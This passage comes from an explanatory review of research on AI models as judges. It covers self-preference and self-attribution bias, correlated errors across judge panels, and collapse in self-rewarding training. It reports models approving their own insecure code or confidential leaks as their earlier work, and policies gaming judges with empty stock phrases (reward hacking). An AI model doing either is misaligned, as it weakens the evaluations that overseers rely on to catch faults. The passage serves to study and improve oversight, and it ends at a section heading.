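Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by taking questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with another model's answer that was also worse. They measured self-preference as the difference between the judge's probability of voting for its own worse answer and its probability of voting for the replacement. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 19 points. On mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own wrong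 answers 41% of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was largest in some of the bigger models, such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some results depend on few questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had only 50 wrong answers on the knowledge test.

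### Criteria that a program can check

A rubric might leave less room for bias than a choice between two answers, since the judge only decides whether an answer meets one stated requirement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 judges and criteria that a program can verify. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and others were 5,685 software tests, where the judge decided whether a piece of code would pass.

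Each judge's self-preference ratio is the rate at which it wrongly passed criteria that its own answers had failed, divided by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. For code, most judges clearly favoured their own answers, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.

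The ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct. A judge could have the same ratio if it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failed tests and 10% of its own, and it would still be fairly good at judging its own code.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and GPT-5 made no errors in its own favour in the easiest group. The related model GPT-OSS-120B had an overall ratio of 6.0, but only 1.1 in the hardest group, which is consistent with no bias.

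This check doesn't fully answer Roytburg and colleagues' objection. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it will probably misread it the same way when it judges the code. It would then pass its own faulty code because it repeated the mistake, not because it favours itself. Grouping by average difficulty can't separate these two causes, but testing GPT-5 on another model's code with the same fault could.

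Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, using a majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as telling a patient to stop taking warfarin, and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals. The two Llama judges scored their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

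### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a correct answer by comparing answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

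Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers compared this rate, $\rho$, with the rate at which the model consistently chose a designated answer when both came from other models:

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

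A model can score as neutral because it is bad at judging. Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no bias because it hardly ever gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped. Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test that required them to pick the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between.

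The method has two weaknesses. First, it relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to determine which answers are equal, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones. Second, the baseline counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a judge's preference for, say, short answers cancels out of it. If the judge also writes short answers, the method still counts that preference as self-preference.

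### Where the studies disagree

Four models appear in both of the larger 2026 studies. The first three columns of figures show ratios from Pombal and colleagues, where 1 means no bias. The last column shows bias in percentage points from Yang, Hu and colleagues, where 0 means no bias. The two studies may have used different releases of the Qwen model.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Code | Health answers | Pairs of equal quality |
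|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | −22.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | +18.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +9.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours its own answers on code but disfavours them in open comparisons. The Gemma models are nearly fair with a rubric but strongly biased without one. The judging format probably explains some of this, since Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria. A judge's bias therefore seems to depend on the task as much as on the judge, so a developer can't rely on a bias measurement from another study.

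The studies also disagree about whether stronger models are more biased. Roytburg and colleagues found that the excess tended to persist in larger models, while Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

Later studies mostly do not show that judges favour their own answers less when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues did report that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. But Roytburg and colleagues, who used the swapped answers as a control, found inconsistent effects, including more self-preference in some Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce it in a test on simple instructions.

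How much these biases matter depends on what the judge compares. On a leaderboard, a bonus for the judge's own answers directly changes the ranking. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes every answer, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. Training suffers if the judge is more lenient towards bad answers than good ones, because this narrows the score gap that the policy learns from. The effect on the policy is the same whether the judge is lenient because it prefers its own answers or because it fails to recognise their errors.

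### When the conversation presents an action as the judge's own

A chat model reads a conversation as turns, some from the user and some from itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Attribution Bias* that a model may judge the same work differently depending on whose turn it appears in. In the baseline, they pasted the work into a user's message in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other version, they placed the work in the model's own previous turn and then asked for a rating.

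One study tested ten models on code and on actions such as sending email. In one test, researchers planted comments in software projects to lead models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve it. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

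The leniency was greatest for bad work. Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model rated code that passed its tests above code that failed them. The figure was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Because this bonus is uneven, it doesn't cancel out in training. In the critique stage of Constitutional AI, the model also criticises an answer it has just given, though Khullar and colleagues did not test it.

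Telling the model that it or another model had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The work's position in the conversation mattered more, mainly when the model had actually written it. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from other models could therefore miss the problem. In the code test, such examples gave a figure of 0.99 in every format.

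Khullar and colleagues note that the result looks like collusion between copies of a model, although the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long projects is unknown.

### Preference that passes through training data

A judge can also favour answers from a model trained on its own output or a related model's. Developers often train small models on answers written by a large one, and the small model picks up the large one's wording and layout. If the large model or a relative then acts as judge, it may score answers higher for sharing that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this score inflation its name and distinguishes three relationships between the model that writes the data and the judge. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to one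 family.

For their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They then had pairs of students compete, with the large models as judges. For students $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher, and $A_i$ is its average win rate across the two teachers. If each student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

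The score was 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for the other when GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers. It was 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini, and close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means that the two judges agree about the students, but they could still share a preference that other judges or people don't have.

The effect grew with the share of AI-written answers in the training data and was strongest in the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up superficial features such as format. Outsiders can't easily rule out leakage because most developers don't disclose their training data.

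### What a panel can add

If one judge is biased, several might correct each other. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

The panel's error rate is 10.4%, about half that of a single judge. If the three judges always err on the same answers, the rate stays at 20% and the developer pays three times as much without any gain in accuracy.

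Real panels fall somewhere between. A simple way to picture this is that the judges act as one in a share $c$ of cases and independently in the rest, which gives an error rate of

$$0.2\,c + 0.104\,(1-c)$$

In this model, $c$ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. Some other patterns of error are worse. If each mistake is made by exactly two of the three judges, and each pair errs together on a different 10% of answers, each judge is still wrong 20% of the time but the majority is wrong 30% of the time.

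### How similar models' errors are

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so their rate of agreement can overstate how similar they are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far models' agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

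Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

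Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found, using data on more than 350 models, that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

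The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on right answers that the key marks as wrong. But a developer whose judges all make the same tempting error still has a problem.

The most direct test of a panel comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

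$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The result can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many similar judges a developer adds. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they all agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In the simple model above, if three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the majority would be wrong in about 14% of cases.

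Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are matters of interpretation. The pattern also appeared on a benchmark of preferences between answers, where nine judges amounted to 2.0 independent votes. The panel still had some use, because its members averaged about 67.5% and a developer without correct labels wouldn't know which was best.

Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

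### What the remedies leave in place

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge favouring its own. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study still favoured their own answers when the prompts named no author, and Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author made little difference. A related judge may be responding to the answer's style and reasoning, which remain visible. Moving the answer into a new conversation helps more because it largely avoids self-attribution bias, but the judge can still prefer its own style or miss its own mistakes.

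Using a judge from another model family removes the most direct form of self-preference. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend reserving one model family for evaluation only, but warn that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Preference leakage also remains if the policy learned from that family's answers.

Another family is also a weak protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

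$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why accuracy matters more than low correlation. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. A developer who replaces a good judge with a worse one from another family may therefore lose more from the lower accuracy than they gain from the diversity. Pombal and colleagues found a similar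 pattern when they tested a panel of judges from five families. The panel reduced self-preference without removing it, and the quality of its members contributed more than the variety of families.

Better ways of combining votes also cannot make up for a lack of independence among judges. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to reliable judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

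Another problem is that one familiar feature of an answer can improve the judge's opinion of the rest. To address this, Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before.

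The average comes from only four models, all of which had strongly favoured themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat improved by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less, by roughly 10% to 19% depending on how one computes the average. LongCat still kept a bias of about 9 points. Splitting a judgment doesn't always reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more of it when judges checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list. Separate scoring also takes more computation, and it can't correct a factual error about any one dimension. A judge that wrongly accepts that food removes the bleeding risk of ibuprofen will give the wrong verdict on accuracy however many other qualities it scores.

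Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can expose some shared errors without labels. They give two judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors that are consistent. Two judges would pass if they both accepted the false claim that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin and rejected its opposite.

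## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts

A judge's mistakes can grow during training because each verdict changes the model that writes the next answers. In a self-rewarding system, that same model also gives the next verdicts.

Most experiments in which a model trains on its own verdicts use mathematics problems, because researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check the results. Accuracy often rises about as much as it does with training on correct answers, then collapses if training continues.

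### Sharpening

The simplest way for a model to judge its own answers is by a vote. The model answers a problem several times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct. Attempts that reached it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out what training on such a reward does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks answers against a known solution. Unsupervised RLVR replaces that solution with signals such as this vote.

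Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ now, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best new policy is

$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the update with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the majority answer's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the update for a problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

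| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite (wrong) | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Correct | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| All others | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The correct answer started as a close second but almost disappears. If the favourite had been correct, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 45% to 98%, because the formula does not depend on which answer is true. Training that strengthens whatever the model already favours in this way is called *sharpening*.

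Real training takes many small steps in this direction. On one problem that He and colleagues tracked, the majority answer's share rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. They prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

If a model's answers to each problem sharpened independently, its final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which its most common answer was correct at the start. For example, a model might be right in 45% of its attempts, while its most common answer is correct on 60% of problems. Sharpening would then raise its accuracy to 60% and no further. The gain would come only from the model no longer giving its less common answers, even though it would look as if the model had learned mathematics.

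To see how often training corrects an error, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model for confidence in its own solution, which also leads to sharpening. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

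The same researchers then trained the model on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems was as good or better with training on majority votes as with training on the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to this decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

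Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers it. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Across repeated runs, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

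Training on wrong votes did not always make a model worse. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, its votes on these problems were never correct, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved. Training had made the model give its most common answer more often in general, which helps wherever that answer is right. Part of any early gain may also come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

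*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches of problems instead of single ones, and examines whether the errors in the votes have a component in common. On this view, wrong votes do little damage if their errors are unrelated, because their effects on the model largely cancel out, but errors that all push in one direction add up. The paper also notes that it is still unclear when training without labels works. Some reported gains came from meaningless rewards, or from test problems that were already in the training data.

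### How one problem changes the answers to others

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why a larger training set should be more dangerous, or why, in the most extreme form of collapse, a model gives the same answer to every problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that both occur because all problems share the same model.

Take $N$ yes-or-no problems, and let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model leans towards yes on problem $i$. Part of that leaning is specific to the problem. Another part comes from parameters that move every answer in the same direction, such as a general bias towards yes. Under majority voting, the leaning changes on average as

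$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

Here $F$ is the push that a problem's own vote produces, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. The first term is ordinary sharpening, which weakens as $N$ grows because the model trains on each problem less often. The second term doesn't weaken, because every problem contributes to it.

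Suppose half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, each with 62% confidence. Training pushes the two halves in opposite directions with equal strength, so the shared bias stays at zero. Then random variation moves every problem slightly towards yes, leaving the yes problems at 63% and the no problems at 61%. For problems this uncertain, a stronger leaning produces a stronger push, so the yes problems now outweigh the no problems and move everything further towards yes. Above about 79% confidence (for votes among three answers), the process reverses, because the push weakens as a problem becomes nearly settled.

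The outcome therefore depends on a race. If the individual problems settle first, each keeps its own answer. If the shared bias grows large enough first, it carries all of them to the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. With more problems each one takes longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow.

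In simulations with 62% starting confidence, the threshold was about 5,750 problems for a weak shared part ($\lambda = 0.035$) and 60 for a strong one ($\lambda = 0.28$). Above the threshold, the reward reached nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold was 536, close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but this is a coincidence because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely.

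Ding ran a more direct test on a small neural network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, he built the network so that no parameter could move all answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When he restored a shared bias, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run failed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a network of this size.

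The theory was worse at predicting whether collapse would happen. Forecasts based on the loop before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Under the theory, one setting had almost no uncertain problems and therefore no danger of collapse, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory treats the network's internal connections as fixed, although they change during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

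A bonus for balancing yes and no answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Monitoring for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes collapse to feedback on answers combined with shared parameters. In its analysis, collapse to a single common answer is inevitable, whereas Ding's analysis includes conditions under which collapse never occurs. The stable runs on small training sets fit Ding's version better, although they lasted only 600 steps and might have collapsed later. To prevent collapse, *Don't Peek* proposes letting the reward change the reasoning but not the words of the final answer.

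### Asking the model whether it is right

A vote only works when answers can be compared exactly. The analysis by He and colleagues also excludes systems such as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) study something closer to Yuan and colleagues' system. They give their model a problem and its own solution and ask a question such as "Is the answer correct?" They call this a meta-question because the same wording works for every problem. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "yes".

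In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on school mathematics problems, and the current version of the model always served as the judge. The judge was never shown the correct answers, but accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training on correct answers.

When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy had learned wording that made the judge accept its answers, much as policies trained on fixed rubrics learn to satisfy a criterion without meeting its purpose.

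Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the policy's own verdicts with those of three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before. The policy had found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

Showing the judge the true answers to 10% of problems kept accuracy stable throughout the extended run. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that carefully choosing which problems to label can also lessen collapse in training by majority vote.

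Rentschler and Roberts suggest that one labelled problem in a hundred can be enough because the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of their reward, the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "yes", may also contribute. Suppose a stock phrase raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge isn't given the answer. The reward rises by only about 0.1. When the judge is given the answer, the probability might be 0.95 for a correct solution and 0.001 for a wrong one, a difference in reward of about 6.9. One labelled problem then pushes towards correct solutions about 70 times as hard as an unlabelled one pushes towards the phrase. GRPO normally rescales the rewards for each problem, which would remove much of this difference, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. If the form of the reward is part of the explanation, 1% might not be enough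 in systems that keep the rescaling, though nobody has tested this.

#### When accuracy never rises

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found no early gain. A Qwen3 model of the same size answered similar problems, but in a format that left it no room to work through them, then judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

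Part of the acceptance comes from correct answers and part from wrong ones. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and $m$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones, the gap between accepted and correct answers is

$$(1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

A policy that already answers 84% of problems correctly can mislead the judge on at most the other 16%. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 points without reasoning.

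Llama and Gemma judges, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, they accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of favourable verdicts, and the judge did not become more likely to accept wrong answers, so the problem came from rewarding the verdicts rather than from the training method.

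Both models started with low accuracy, but Rentschler and Roberts's reached 90% while Zhou's stayed at 20%. This is probably because Rentschler and Roberts's model could already solve many of the problems when it reasoned well, so training could make good solutions more frequent. Zhou's model rarely produced a correct answer that the verdicts could reinforce, and the easiest way to raise its reward was to make wrong answers more plausible.

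The order in which a judge works also matters. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to solve the problem and then compare, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. When verdicts from the second method were used as the reward, acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero throughout training. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems on its own, far more than the policy, which had no room to reason. If the judge had shared the policy's errors, its independent answers would often have confirmed them.

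Self-judgment also works better when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The right combination is hard to find but easy to check by doing the arithmetic. The accuracy of the model's verdicts dipped after about 200 steps, as training pushed the policy to exploit them, and then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. The instruction-trained version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, so even on this task the result depended on how well the model could judge.

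### The case for stability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their measure of a model's starting state is

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*$ is the answer that the starting model $\pi_0$ considers most likely for prompt $x$. If the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 45% on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is about 2.2. A hesitant model has a much higher value. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the chance that the model still gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

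$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

The second term contains the effect of the starting model. Since $q$ is below 1, this term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first term remains, but more samples reduce it.

This guarantees confidence but not correctness. The favourite answer is the model's own, and the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. In the worked example above, the policy that ended with 98% on the wrong answer would count as a success. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. Their theory and that of He and colleagues describe much the same process, but only He and colleagues consider whether the favoured answer is true.

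The assumptions are also demanding. The model must be able to represent the ideal policy. For every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer must keep a probability of at least $c$ and a lead, set by $\gamma$, over the next most likely answer. For long answers, $c$ is tiny. If each of 200 word fragments has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0000000007. The first term is then so large that the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds a billion samples per round. The guarantee is more informative for short answers, such as a number or a choice between two options.

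Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide a different kind of evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a general tendency to give harmful advice. Each model wrote text, and the next model trained on it. In most experiments, every new model started from the same original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text.

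The traits mostly persisted or faded. Models trained on freely written documents showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 from the fourth round onwards, in only 12 of 270 trials. Results for chat answers were similar and very sensitive to small changes. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers created the first model from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when they used 26. With more data, traits stayed at about the same level for up to 20 rounds.

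When a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by answering almost entirely in emojis. This limits the danger somewhat, because a developer would notice such a model before releasing it.

Preference training, by contrast, amplified traits under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The model learned to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, and each round continued from the last. Coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When the researchers restarted each round from the original model, amplification occurred in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second round.

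The sharpening formula helps to explain the contrast. If every answer gets the same reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ cancels out, which leaves $\pi' = \pi$. Training a model to copy its own answers without selection should therefore change nothing on average, apart from copying errors. Preference training does select, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, and the changes add up if each round starts where the last one ended.

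This also limits what the reassuring results can show about AI judges. In the copying experiments, no model graded or selected the answers. In preference training, the newer answer always won by design. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who keep preferring the newest model, but a self-rewarding loop could behave the same way if its judge consistently favoured a trait. A judge that was neutral towards the trait or penalised it would not create this pressure.

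### Which conditions predict harm

The accuracy of the first verdicts matters most. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by deliberately corrupting a model's verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B answered prompts about safety and judged its own answers. At the start, its verdicts matched reference verdicts from GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers. Three rounds of self-rewarding then raised the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%.

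The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts. Reversing 5% lowered the initial agreement to 80.6% and almost eliminated the gain. Reversing 15% lowered it to 72.1%, and answer quality fell by 13.3 points. A fairly small drop in agreement can thus separate a loop that works from one that fails. The threshold depends on the model and task, so 80% isn't a general safety limit. Yuan and colleagues' model agreed with human rankings about 79% of the time before self-training but still improved.

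Updating the judge together with the policy makes bad verdicts worse. In a comparison that started from 72.1% agreement, Zhu and colleagues tested the usual loop, which updates the judge, against one that kept the judge fixed. After an identical first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 with the fixed one. Most of the damage came from the judge getting worse, not from its original errors. Rentschler and Roberts, however, saw little difference between a fixed and a changing judge before the late collapse. The two results are consistent if a changing judge does little harm while most verdicts are right but amplifies errors once too many are wrong.

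Reversing verdicts at random is probably milder than what happens in practice, because a real judge makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answer, which a policy can learn to produce. GPT-5's verdicts are also not the same as human judgments of safety.

How long a model can train on its own majority votes before collapsing also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues trained seven models this way and recorded how long each lasted before almost none of its rewards were correct. One Llama base model failed within 40 steps, while a version that had already been trained on example answers improved first and collapsed later. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring how long a model lasts takes less than a fifth of the computation of full training. They describe this measurement as needing no labels, but they define a correct reward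 by comparing it with the true answer, so a developer would need some known answers to use it.

Together, these results suggest that the danger is greatest in a long run on many varied tasks, where the judge changes with the policy, is often wrong at the start, and never receives a correct answer from outside. A short run on familiar problems is much safer, especially if the developer can tell when to stop. The most dangerous combination is also commercially attractive, because developers most want to avoid labeling large sets of hard tasks.

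### From mathematics to values

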